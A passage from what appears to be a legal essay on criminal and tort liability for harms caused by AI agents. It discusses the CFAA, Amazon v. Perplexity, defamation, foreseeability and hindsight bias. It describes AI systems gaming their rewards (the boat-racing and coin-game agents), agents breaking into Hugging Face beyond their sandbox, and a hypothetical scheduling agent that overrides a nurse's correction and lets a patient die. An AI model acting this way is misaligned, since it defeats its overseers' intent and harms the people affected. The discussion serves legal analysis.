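Courts can also ascribe collective knowledge to a company. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by using several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank was legally required to report these withdrawals but didn't. The trial judge told the jurors that the bank knew everything its employees knew between them, and the appeals court approved this instruction. Otherwise, a company could avoid knowing something by dividing the information among its staff.

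Suppose the hospital agent writes in its log that the patient will not survive a week's delay, and no employee reads the log. The reasoning in the bank case suggests that the hospital should not benefit from having left that fact with a machine. But agents write far more than anyone can read, and much of it is guesswork, so a company treated as knowing all of it would be treated as knowing many false things. Collective knowledge also combines only facts, not aims. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a federal appeals court refused to let a jury find that a company had a guilty state of mind by combining information held by innocent employees.

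### Reading the developer's mind from the system

Under Mukherjee and Chang's proposal, Operational Agency, courts would treat three observable features of an AI system as evidence about the people who made it. The system's goal-directedness would serve as a proxy for intent, its predictive processing for foresight, and its safety architecture for the standard of care. The system itself would bear no guilt. A second tool, the Operational Agency Graph, maps how the people, companies and AI systems affected one another, so that a court can divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users.

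In the hospital case, an investigator might record that the agent kept rearranging the lists to fill the theatres, that it estimated how long each operation would take, and that no doctor had to approve its changes. She would then trace each feature to whoever was responsible for it. Perhaps the developer had rewarded the agent for full theatres, and the hospital had switched off the approval step to save time.

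This improves on presuming intent because the investigator has to find facts about the particular system. The evidence about safeguards also leads fairly directly to the people who decided whether to include them. Goal-directedness is less reliable evidence.

Mukherjee and Chang think that courts can look past a system to the human choices behind it, partly because its behaviour comes from processes optimised for reward signals. Training does work roughly like that. But to infer what the developer wanted from what the agent pursues, a court would have to assume that the developer rewarded what it wanted and that the agent learned to pursue what was rewarded, and either assumption can be false.

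In 2016 OpenAI described an agent trained to play a boat-racing game. The designers wanted the boat to finish the race, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the way. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly, while catching fire and crashing into other boats. On average, it scored about 20% higher than human players. Anyone who inferred the designers' purpose from the agent's behaviour would have been wrong.

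The coin game that Ward and colleagues discuss shows the other failure. The designers rewarded the agent for collecting the coin, but it learned only to head for the end of the level.

An agent's apparent goal is therefore poor evidence of what its developer wanted. The reward is better evidence, because the developer chose it and probably wrote it down. If the developer rewarded full operating theatres and set no penalty for delaying urgent patients, the family could argue that this was careless, or reckless if an engineer had warned of the danger. They could make that argument from the design documents, whatever the agent had learned to pursue.

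Mukherjee and Chang offer these features as evidence, not conclusive proof, and describe their framework as both a sword and a shield. A developer could defend itself with records showing that it had rewarded urgency.

### Computer crime

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, or CFAA, is the main federal law against hacking. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face started a debate about whether it can apply when an AI agent breaks into a computer that nobody told it to enter. Much of the answer depends on where each offence puts the mental state:

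| Offence | State of mind about getting in | State of mind about the result |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information through unauthorised access | Intentional | None required |
| Causing damage by sending a program or command | Access not required, but the sending must be knowing | Intentional |
| Recklessly causing damage through unauthorised access | Intentional | Reckless |
| Causing damage and loss through unauthorised access | Intentional | None required |

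*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a note from the law firm Ballard Spahr, suggests that the reckless damage offence could cover a company that disables a model's safeguards and runs it connected to outside networks. But recklessness in that offence applies only to the damage, and the prosecutor must first prove that the defendant intended to access the computer. Voss, who isn't a lawyer, also says that hacking can't be committed negligently.

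Cohen and colleagues rely on two cases. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a graduate student whose self-copying program spread across the early internet and did far more damage than he had expected. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court let a claim proceed against a car maker whose remote software update had caused damage. Neither defendant wanted the damage, but Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche deliberately sent its update to its customers' cars. A developer that seals its agent inside a test environment, by contrast, is trying to keep it out of other people's computers. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

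A developer that was almost certain its agent would break out might still lack the required intent. Congress changed "knowingly" to "intentionally" in the access offence in 1986, and according to the Senate report, the access had to be the person's conscious objective. This corresponds to purpose, the highest of the Model Penal Code's four grades of culpability.

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 leaves a similar gap. A person commits the basic offence under section 1 by causing a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access that they know is unauthorised. They need not have a particular computer in mind, so a developer that released an agent to break into any computer it could find would have no defence in not knowing which ones it would target. But the prosecution must prove that some person intended unauthorised access, and the London law firm Mishcon de Reya doubts that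 anyone at OpenAI did (*OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face*, 2026). Another section of the Act covers people who recklessly impair a computer, but they too must know that the act is unauthorised.

A prosecutor might instead argue that the model itself had the required intent. Voss describes a commentary on the legal news site Above the Law that makes this argument, on the ground that the models deliberately tried to get into Hugging Face. The court would have to accept that a model can have the intent the statute requires, and then attribute that intent to the company. One US appeals court has since made it harder to argue that a model can have such intent.

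### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an AI assistant that can shop for its users. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a summary by a law firm, the assistant works on Amazon's site as follows:

1. The browser, running on the user's own computer, fetches a page from Amazon.
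2. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The assistant carries them out in the user's browser.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use its store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off the site while the case continued. Perplexity appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, arguing among other things that any intent to enter password-protected pages such as the checkout belonged to the user who gave the instruction. Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers were not passive, because they directed the assistant. At the hearing in June, one judge asked, "Does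 an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a Reuters report republished by Stockopedia.

The court didn't have to answer him, because it found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all, and it lifted the order on that ground on 4 August 2026. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person. It concluded that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The user accessed Amazon, since the user's browser contacted Amazon's servers and Perplexity's servers never did. The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief supporting Perplexity, observed that questions about AI intent had turned out irrelevant.

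The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges read ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. The CFAA has the same meaning in civil and criminal cases, so on Amazon's reading, ordinary shoppers might have committed a crime by helping the assistant get in.

The ruling decides only what counts as "access" under the CFAA and a similar California statute, on the facts before the court. The judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, and noted that Amazon could still restrict its customers through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray add that the result could change if an agent contacted the other company's servers directly or acted with less direction from its user. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman suggests that a software provider could help its users so much that the law would treat the provider as the one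 acting, though how much help that would take is undefined.

Calling the assistant a tool also leaves some questions of intent open. The court could attribute the access to the user because she had told the assistant to shop on Amazon, and it did. But suppose she asks an agent to find her a cheap kettle, and it breaks into a shop's private server to get a discount code. If the agent is a tool, perhaps she accessed the server, but she didn't intend to. The law firm Shumaker makes the related point that statutes about what a person "knows" or "intends" may still force courts to decide whose intent to attach to an agent's actions.

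The dispute has shifted back towards contract law and the conduct of people. *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the appeals court left its ruling in place in September. Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The complaint also alleges that the behaviour of Perplexity's own servers contradicted what the company had told the appeals court, which matters because the ruling depended on what those servers did. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that the district judge indicated at a November hearing that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's employees might be viable. Such a claim would concern people, whose intent a court knows how to investigate. By 1 December the judge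 had narrowed the lawsuit but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026).

### Defamation and copyright

A public figure who sues for defamation in the United States must prove actual malice, which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Recklessness here is subjective, meaning that the publisher must actually have had serious doubts about whether the statement was true. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask whether a language model had doubts. They compare the model to a defectively designed product rather than a careless journalist, because a model doesn't research a story before writing it. They would ask whether its designers took reasonable care in choosing training material, testing the model, filtering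 its output and warning users.

Ayres and Balkin would ask about intent only for human users. They would find actual malice if someone writes a prompt to get defamatory material about a public figure, whether or not the material is true. They would expect a user who simply passes on what the model wrote to take reasonable steps to check it first.

*Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) was the first US defamation case over chatbot output to reach a ruling on these issues. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued, and a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, since OpenAI warned users about errors and the journalist soon established that the claim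 was false. It also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent, or that anyone there had known of the false statement or doubted its truth. Walters argued that OpenAI knew its system made things up, but the court did not think this was enough to show knowledge or doubt about the specific statement.

The court's treatment of malice resembles the limit on substantial certainty. OpenAI knew that some statements would be false, much as the hospital agent's developer knew its error rate, but it didn't know about this one. The result may be different if the company has already received a complaint. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in 2025, alleging that its AI had continued to spread false claims about him after he told the company. They settled, so no court decided whether Meta's knowledge amounted to actual malice. *Walters* is also a state trial court decision, so it doesn't bind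 other courts.

Copyright law doesn't require intent for infringement, but intent can affect the damages. Statutory damages are normally limited to $30,000 per work, but the maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 1,000 works, the maximum would rise from $30 million to $150 million.

Mukherjee and Chang explain why it may be hard to hold anyone responsible when an agent copies works on its own initiative. In their CreatorBot example, the user asked only for a market report, so his instruction may be too general to count as an act of copying. He may also lack the specific knowledge required for contributory infringement and the ability to supervise the agent required for vicarious liability. The developer can argue that the agent is a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses.

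Ayres and Balkin would again look at what the humans did to reduce the risk. To rely on fair use, the exception that allows some unlicensed copying, an AI company would have to take reasonable steps such as blocking outputs that reproduce long passages and updating its filters when copyright owners ask. This would go further than replacing the test for wilfulness, because fair use is a complete defence. A careful company would pay nothing, whereas under the present rules even an innocent infringer usually has to pay something.

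Ayres and Balkin cite a similar proposal in finance, a 2023 US Senate bill that would have made people strictly liable for certain AI-related breaches of securities law, whatever they intended, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the breaches.

### Why criminal law resists presumed intent

The presumption Ayres and Balkin propose closely resembles a jury instruction that the U.S. Supreme Court rejected in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979). David Sandstrom admitted killing a woman but denied doing so purposely or knowingly, as the charge required. The judge told the jury that the law presumes that a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the instruction was unconstitutional. Jurors might have thought that they had to find intent once they found that Sandstrom had acted voluntarily, or that he had to disprove it. Either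 reading would have conflicted with the rule that the prosecution must prove every element of a criminal offence beyond reasonable doubt.

Jurors can still infer intent from a defendant's actions, as long as they aren't required to. English law has had a similar rule since the Criminal Justice Act 1967, under which a jury doesn't have to conclude that a defendant intended a result merely because it was a natural and probable consequence of his actions.

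*Sandstrom*'s protection of defendants still matters when the law presumes the intent of a program, as Ayres and Balkin propose. The program is not on trial, but in a criminal case the presumption would be used to convict somebody else. If a manager could go to prison because the law presumed that her software intended a death, the prosecution would have avoided proving what she herself intended.

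A civil court has more freedom to presume intent, because *Sandstrom* rests on the prosecution's burden in criminal cases. The second remedy also avoids most of the problem. *Sandstrom* restricts how a state proves the elements of a crime, but legislatures still have considerable freedom to choose those elements. A legislature could create an offence that requires only recklessness or negligence, and the prosecution would then have to prove that the manager was reckless or negligent.

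### An offence of careless release

Mishcon de Reya asks whether it should be a crime to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real-world cyber harm. A prosecutor would have to prove that the people who released the system were reckless or negligent, but not what the system was aiming at. In the hospital case, the manager who ignored the worrying test report could be guilty of reckless release, but the one who never thought about urgency could be guilty only if the offence covered negligence.

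Similar offences already exist in other areas. The Model Penal Code includes an offence of recklessly creating a risk of catastrophe with fire, explosives or other dangerous means. In the UK, an organisation commits corporate manslaughter if the way it manages its activities causes a death through a gross breach of its duty of care, and senior management played a substantial part in the breach. Prosecutors don't have to show that any individual intended harm. Neither offence was designed for an agent that steals data without endangering anyone.

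In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch considered punishing AI systems themselves. According to Voss, they concluded that this would require enormous changes to the law, and that smaller changes combined with more civil liability would achieve most of the benefit. The smaller changes they discuss include negligence offences for improperly designing, operating and testing AI.

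Without such an offence, prosecutors tend to charge the nearest human or nobody. Voss gives two examples. In Switzerland, a bot that artists had programmed to buy random items on illegal online markets bought ten ecstasy pills. Police seized the bot, but prosecutors charged nobody. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, although investigators found that the company had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking.

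The choice between recklessness and negligence would affect how developers behave before anything goes wrong. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document every decision to reduce a safeguard, including the risks they considered and who approved it, because a documented risk analysis can be an effective defence to a charge of recklessness. But the same document could prove that the company knew about the risk. If only recklessness were a crime, a developer might decide it was safer not to test for risks. A negligence offence would remove that advantage, because failing to test could itself be the crime. It would also expose people to prosecution for dangers that never occurred to them, though lawmakers could limit the offence to gross departures from reasonable care, as the Model Penal Code does with negligence in general.

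## What a reasonable designer should foresee

Suppose the developer never tested whether the hospital agent ranked urgent patients correctly. To decide whether that was careless, a court would ask what a careful developer would have foreseen. The lawyers could give different but accurate descriptions of what happened. The family's lawyer would say that a scheduling agent put an urgent patient too low on its list, which anyone could have seen coming. The developer's lawyer would describe a freak interaction between the agent's planning and one hospital's records.

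### Duty, breach and proximate cause

In the United States, the family would have to prove that the developer owed the patient a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach in fact led to an injury, and that it was also a proximate cause of the injury, meaning one close enough for liability to be fair. Abungu explains that courts consider foreseeability at three stages:

- Duty: a judge decides whether the developer had any obligation to take care towards people like this patient. In most states, that depends partly on whether harm to them was foreseeable. If the judge finds no duty, the case ends before a jury hears it.
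- Breach: a jury decides whether the developer was careful enough, given how likely and how serious the foreseeable harm was and what precautions were available. The exact injury doesn't matter here. If two people drive home equally drunk, and one hits a mailbox while the other kills two teenagers, both were equally negligent.
- Proximate cause: the jury decides whether the harm that happened was of the same general kind as the harm that was foreseeable. The family could lose if the type of injury, the way it came about or the person who suffered it was too unexpected.

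Judges have disagreed about whether foreseeability belongs under duty or proximate cause since *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928). Railway guards helped a man onto a moving train and dislodged a parcel he was carrying. The parcel contained fireworks, which exploded, and scales at the other end of the platform fell on Helen Palsgraf. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo, for a narrow majority of New York's highest court, held that the railway had breached no duty to her, because nothing about the parcel suggested a danger to someone standing so far away. Judge William Andrews, dissenting, thought everyone owes everyone else a duty to take care, and that proximate cause sets the limits of liability.

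The cardiac patient would probably satisfy Cardozo's test, because he was on the list that the agent was ranking. If the agent's mistakes had instead caused a backlog that forced an ambulance to go to another hospital, and the patient inside had died on the way, his family would have a problem more like Palsgraf's.

### Who should have foreseen it, and when

A court asks what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen, so it needs evidence about what such people know. In 1951 the crew of the ship *Wagon Mound* spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil drifted under a wharf where men were welding. Hot metal ignited cotton waste floating in the oil, and the fire damaged the wharf and two ships.

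In *The Wagon Mound (No 1)* (1961), the owners of a wharf lost their claim for fire damage after a ship spilled oil nearby. The trial judge had found that the defendants could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. They could have foreseen that it would foul the wharf, but the Privy Council held on appeal that this did not make them liable for the fire. In *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1966), the owners of ships damaged in the same fire won. On the evidence in their case, a competent ship's engineer would have realised that there was a small risk of fire, and the crew could easily have avoided it by not spilling the oil. The wharf's owners had had little reason to produce such evidence. They had kept welding above the oil, so proving that the fire was foreseeable would have shown that they were careless too.

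In the hospital case, a careful developer should know that training can produce a system that earns its reward in an unwanted way. *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), by Herbosch, a law professor at KU Leuven, describes a robot vacuum cleaner that ejects dust in order to collect it again. The hospital might not know about this risk, but it would know that heart operations take a long time and that some patients can't wait. Herbosch adds that an organisation doesn't have to understand an AI system to foresee that it will sometimes be wrong. The organisation can take that into account when it decides whether to rely on the system.

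What a designer should foresee also depends on what was known at the time. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), a spinal anaesthetic had paralysed two men in 1947. The hospital had kept the glass ampoules of anaesthetic in disinfectant, which had seeped in through invisible cracks. Doctors did not generally know of this danger until 1951, and the English Court of Appeal held that the hospital had not been negligent. Lord Denning warned against looking at the accident "with 1954 spectacles", but said that the same practice would be negligent in 1954.

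What developers can foresee may change even faster. Rachum-Twaig, in *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?*, recalls Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in March 2016 after it started posting racist and misogynistic messages on Twitter. Microsoft was surprised, but a company that released a similar chatbot a year later could hardly have claimed that it was surprised too. Since developers often keep updating and running their systems after release, a court may have to consider what they could foresee at several dates. The hospital agent's error might have been unforeseeable when the developer released the agent in January, but obvious by June if other hospitals had complained by then.

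### How the level of description decides the case

Two British cases about burns show that liability can depend on how an accident is described. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh took a break and left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in with one of the lamps, which fell into the hole. The paraffin vaporised and exploded, and one boy was severely burned. The explosion was unforeseeable, but the House of Lords still found for the boy because the workers should have foreseen that a lamp might burn a child. He had suffered that kind of harm, even though it came about in an unexpected way.

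In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a worker accidentally knocked an asbestos-cement lid into a vat of very hot liquid. The lid didn't splash anyone, but a minute or two later it caused a chemical reaction that nobody then knew was possible, and the eruption burned a man standing nearby. The Court of Appeal rejected his claim because it regarded an eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash. If the judges had described the harm as burns from hot liquid, he would probably have won.

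The hospital agent's error allows the same choice of description. Described as a kind of harm, the error is that an agent that decides the order of surgeries ranked an urgent patient too low, and he died waiting. Any careful developer would have foreseen that kind of harm.

The case sounds like a freak accident when described as an exact chain of events, because no developer could have predicted all of them. The agent had learned in training to favour short operations. One day, an operating theatre closed for repairs, two hernia patients became available, and a doctor raised the estimate for a cardiac operation from four hours to six. The agent moved both hernia patients ahead of the cardiac patient. A nurse moved him back, but the agent ran again overnight and reversed her change.

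Rachum-Twaig observes that choosing a level of description is partly a technical matter and partly a normative one. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* offers some guidance by limiting liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. In one of its examples, a hunter hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it on her toe. Giving her the gun was careless because she might shoot someone, so the hunter isn't liable for the injury to her toe.

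A careful developer would test how an agent ranks urgent patients because a bad ranking could kill one of them. If the developer was careless not to run that test, the patient's death is the kind of harm the test was meant to prevent, and the hernia patients and the theatre repairs are only details of how it happened. If instead the agent ranked patients correctly but a garbled record made it look as if this patient had already had his operation, the missing test would have nothing to do with his death. The family would then have to point to some other carelessness, such as a failure to check incoming data.

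Under this approach, the right level of description is the one a careful developer would have used when deciding what to test. The approach works well when the family can name a precaution the developer failed to take. It helps a court less if the family complains that the developer released an agent nobody understood, because almost any harm could result from that.

### Abungu's argument about design choices

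Developers may argue that they could not have foreseen a harm precisely because nobody understands how their agents reach decisions. Abungu thinks that courts should not let them benefit from this. His argument has five steps:

1. Agents are opaque and unpredictable because of design choices that developers make.
2. Developers make these choices because they want agents to be accurate, efficient and commercially successful.
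3. A developer shouldn't escape liability because of an obscurity that it created for its own benefit.
4. In some states, the foreseeability test at the duty stage allows developers to do so.
5. Courts in those states should therefore relax the test in favour of injured people.

Abungu explains the first step with an example from the law professor Andrew Selbst and colleagues. An engineer designing a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, but not where the beans come from. Abungu calls such decisions abstraction choices. The developer of an agent might likewise specify a reward and let training produce whatever behaviour earns it. If the developer later says that nobody could have known how the agent would rank this patient, that uncertainty is a result of the developer's own decision.

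For the third step, Abungu points to cases in which a defendant's own conduct had made it hard for the injured person to prove a claim. One is *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970). A father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign the law required for pools without one. There were no witnesses, so their family couldn't show how they had died. The California Supreme Court made the motel prove that its failure had not caused the deaths. But the motel had broken a safety law, whereas building an agent from a neural network is not generally unlawful or careless. *Haft* therefore supports Abungu's conclusion only if choosing an opaque design was wrong, or if choosing one for profit is enough.

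The fourth step depends on the state. Oregon courts effectively presume at the duty stage that harm was foreseeable. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty but allow exceptions for policy reasons. New York courts look closely at the facts of each case. In a state like New York, the developer could argue that the agent's planning interacted with the hospital's data in a way that no reasonable developer could have anticipated, and a judge might dismiss the claim without a trial. Abungu notes that Kentucky's courts moved away from a similar approach because judges had been dismissing too many cases.

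His proposed framework has three parts:

- Courts would keep the existing rules on foreseeability wherever they already favour injured people, as Oregon's do.
- At the duty stage, courts that now examine the detailed facts would instead ask whether the case falls into a broad category, which is any personal injury caused by the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of the defendant's agent. Courts that allow policy exceptions would reserve them for extraordinary circumstances, such as a serious threat to national security.
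- Juries would continue to examine the facts when they consider breach and proximate cause.

The hospital case falls into this category because a patient died and the agent malfunctioned or was pursuing the wrong goal. The family would not have to link the death to any particular design choice. The judge would let the case go to the jury, but the family could still lose if the jury decided that the developer had tested the agent properly or that the death was too remote from any carelessness.

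Abungu limits the proposal to US negligence claims against developers over personal injuries caused by highly autonomous agents. If an agent stole data or emptied a bank account, the existing rules would apply. He justifies covering only personal injury by arguing that tort law has long protected people's bodies more strongly than their money. But his main argument, that developers create the obscurity and profit from it, would apply equally to data theft.

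### Whether a more transparent system was available

The first step of Abungu's argument is most persuasive if the developer could have built an equally capable agent that people understood. He lists more transparent systems, including decision trees, sets of written rules and shallow neural networks, but acknowledges that developers often reject them because they would be less accurate or harder to scale. Nobody knows how to build a decision tree that can do the work of a general-purpose agent, such as reading a doctor's email, looking up the patient's notes and rearranging a week of operations.

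The case for transparent alternatives is stronger for narrow tasks. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist whose work Abungu cites, argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. In one of her examples, three short rules based on age, sex and previous offences predict whether someone will be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring system used in US courts. Ranking patients for surgery may be such a task. The hospital could have used a language model to read the notes and an ordinary program, with a written rule about urgency, to set the order. If that would have worked about as well, the developer and the hospital chose an opaque system over a good alternative.

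Abungu considers the objection that these systems are inherently opaque. He replies that building a neural network is still a form of abstraction, and that developers could make it less opaque by choosing more carefully. He also dismisses the argument that companies already spend heavily on interpretability research, because he thinks they treat it as secondary to performance. Neither reply shows that an equally capable transparent agent was available. He could respond that this doesn't matter, because the developer could have chosen not to sell the agent. But then the developer would be at fault for taking a risk for profit, whatever design it used, which is closer to an argument for strict liability, or liability without fault.

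Herbosch offers a different reason to prefer transparent systems. With the same supervision effort, people should catch more of the errors of a system they can understand. This is plausible if the systems are otherwise equal. But a transparent agent that misranks one urgent patient in 100, with doctors catching half of these errors, is still much more dangerous than an opaque agent that misranks one in 10,000, even if doctors catch none of its errors. Herbosch acknowledges that complex models are inherently harder to explain.

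A developer can foresee what an agent will do without understanding why. The hospital agent's developer could have given it a thousand invented waiting lists, each with an urgent patient who needed a long operation, and counted how often it ranked that patient too low. If the agent did so on 50 of the lists, the developer would know that it had a dangerous tendency, even if no expert on its internals could explain it. The family can therefore answer the claim that nobody could have known by showing that a careful developer would have run this test, without having to show that the developer chose to make the agent opaque.

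### Whether a foreseeable category is enough

Herbosch thinks existing law can deal with unpredictable AI, because an injured person only has to show that the category of harm was foreseeable. If someone relies on an AI system to analyse medical scans, for example, it is foreseeable that the system will get some of them wrong, even if nobody can say which. He makes this argument mainly about organisations that use AI, but also applies it to developers. He believes scholars who see a crisis exaggerate how different AI is from earlier technologies.

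According to Abungu, the law professor Gabriel Weil reaches a similar conclusion about proximate cause. Weil would hold developers liable if they should have anticipated the general risk, even if they could not have anticipated the specific harm. In a state like New York, Weil's proposal would not help the family if the judge had already found that the developer owed the patient no duty. Abungu's proposal would get the family to a jury, but they might then lose because the jury described the accident too narrowly. The family would be better off with both proposals than with either one alone.

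Rachum-Twaig is much less confident about the existing law. He argues that AI systems are unforeseeable by design, since there would be no point in using AI if its designers could predict every choice. He accepts that many of the harms are still foreseeable. A self-driving car may run a red light for reasons nobody can explain, but everyone knows that running red lights hurts people. He worries that advanced systems will be able to cause almost any type of harm, including types nobody has thought of.

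Product liability law would not solve this problem, he argues, because it too relies on foreseeability. A manufacturer is liable for a bad design or a missing warning only if it could have reduced a foreseeable risk. Negligence law requires comparing the cost of a precaution with the risk it would reduce, and it is not obvious how to do that if nobody can estimate the risk.

The harms of an AI system can be foreseeable even if its purpose is to make decisions that its designers haven't worked out. A company hires people partly so that it doesn't have to work out every decision in advance, yet it can foresee that a delivery driver might hit a cyclist. But Rachum-Twaig's worry about new types of harm is reasonable, and Herbosch partly shares it. Herbosch's reassurance is based on systems that perform specific tasks, and he accepts that the category of harm may become unpredictable as agents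 become more autonomous. A buyer can list what might go wrong more easily for software that reads scans than for an agent that can write programs, send emails and spend money.

A careful developer can still narrow the possibilities by looking at what the agent has access to. An agent that can only change the order of surgeries can harm patients by making them wait. If it can also send emails, it might disclose their medical records. If it can run its own programs on a computer connected to the internet, it could cause many more kinds of harm, and a developer that gave it this access would find it hard to argue that there were too many to consider.

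### The objection that everything becomes foreseeable

If courts describe harms broadly enough, almost any accident is foreseeable. Rachum-Twaig argues that a broad description would leave foreseeability with no role in tort law and make defendants liable for risks they could do nothing about. Abungu's category, any personal injury caused by an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction, is so broad that it is hard to think of an injury caused by an agent that it would leave out.

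Abungu replies that he would use the category only to decide whether the developer had a duty. The jury would still consider whether the developer had taken reasonable care and whether the particular harm was foreseeable. This is a good answer as long as courts don't use the broad category at those later stages. If a jury could find proximate cause merely because some personal injury was foreseeable, the hunter would be liable for the injury to the child's toe.

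The law professors Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object to removing foreseeability from the duty stage for a different reason. They argue that liability for unforeseeable harms won't make people more careful, because nobody can take precautions against something they can't foresee. Abungu responds that his proposal moves the foreseeability inquiry to a later stage without abolishing it, and that a broader duty could still encourage developers to use more transparent designs.

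Some precautions also work against dangers that nobody has specifically predicted. Rachum-Twaig therefore proposes that the law require the people responsible for an AI system to monitor it, build in an emergency brake, and keep supporting and patching it. Anyone who failed to do so would be presumed negligent and held liable. Compliance would protect them from some claims, such as product liability, and an injured person would have to prove some other negligence on their part.

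In the hospital, monitoring might have saved the patient. Someone watching for urgent patients who had moved down the list would have noticed him, whatever the agent's reason for moving him. The emergency brake would have helped only if somebody had noticed in time to use it. Under this scheme, a court wouldn't have to decide whether the exact error was foreseeable, but the people who wrote the rules would have to foresee which safeguards were worth requiring. A developer might also do only what the rules required.

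Even if a harm was foreseeable, the developer may not have been negligent. A car maker can foresee that some of its cars will kill people, but that alone doesn't make it careless to sell them. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties. If the developer had tested the hospital agent thoroughly and one patient had died anyway, his family could not have won on a broad view of foreseeability alone.

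### Hindsight bias

When jurors consider what the developer should have foreseen, they already know that the patient died. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias.

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people to judge whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. One group decided before any flood, and 24% thought the risk justified the precaution. Another group received similar evidence but learned that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed, and 57% found the city negligent. Telling a third group to guard against hindsight made no significant difference.

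If juries in AI cases behave like these participants, some will condemn developers for decisions the jurors would have thought reasonable at the time. Judges may be affected too. *Inside the Judicial Mind* (Chris Guthrie, Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich, 2001) reports that, among 167 federal magistrate judges, knowing the outcome of an appeal strongly influenced which outcome they said had been most likely. Leaving foreseeability to a judge at the duty stage therefore doesn't remove the problem.

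Hindsight makes an accident look more predictable, while a detailed description of how it happened makes it look less so. There is no reason to expect these effects to cancel out, so a court would do better to look at records from before the accident.

It could begin by establishing the date of the decision that the family says was careless, such as the release of the agent or a later update. It could then collect what was available on that date, including the developer's test results, reports of earlier incidents, published warnings, and the system card, in which the developer describes the model's abilities, risks and test results. Experts who didn't know what had happened to the patient could read these records and list the harms they would have worried about. If most of them listed urgent patients waiting too long, the developer could not dismiss the family's claim as hindsight.

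The most useful of these records would be a test in which this agent misranked urgent patients, provided the developer had seen the results. An earlier incident at another hospital would also be strong evidence, especially if it involved the same model. A published warning, such as Abungu's hospital example, published online in April 2026, may show only that someone had imagined the danger. A developer whose agent made the same mistake in 2027 could not say that nobody had thought of it, but the example doesn't show how likely the mistake was.

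Using published warnings to show that a harm was foreseeable can also reintroduce hindsight bias. People have published so many predictions about AI that a lawyer who knows how an accident happened can probably find one that matches. The court should therefore ask how prominent the warning was at the time, and how many other warnings a careful developer would have had to take equally seriously. A system card's statement that the model "may make mistakes" is weak evidence that a particular accident was foreseeable, because it fits every accident. A report that the model misranked urgent patients in 5% of tests would be much more useful.

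If the system card doesn't mention the danger, the developer may not have looked for it. If the developer adds a test for urgent patients after the death, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally prevents the family from using that change to prove negligence in a federal court. The family would have to use earlier evidence to show that a careful developer would already have been running the test.

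## Reasonable care, defective design and the burden of proof

Even if any careful developer would have foreseen that the hospital agent might leave an urgent patient waiting, the family still has to show that a careful developer would have guarded against it. No developer can afford every possible safeguard, so courts need a way to decide which ones reasonable care requires.

### The Hand formula

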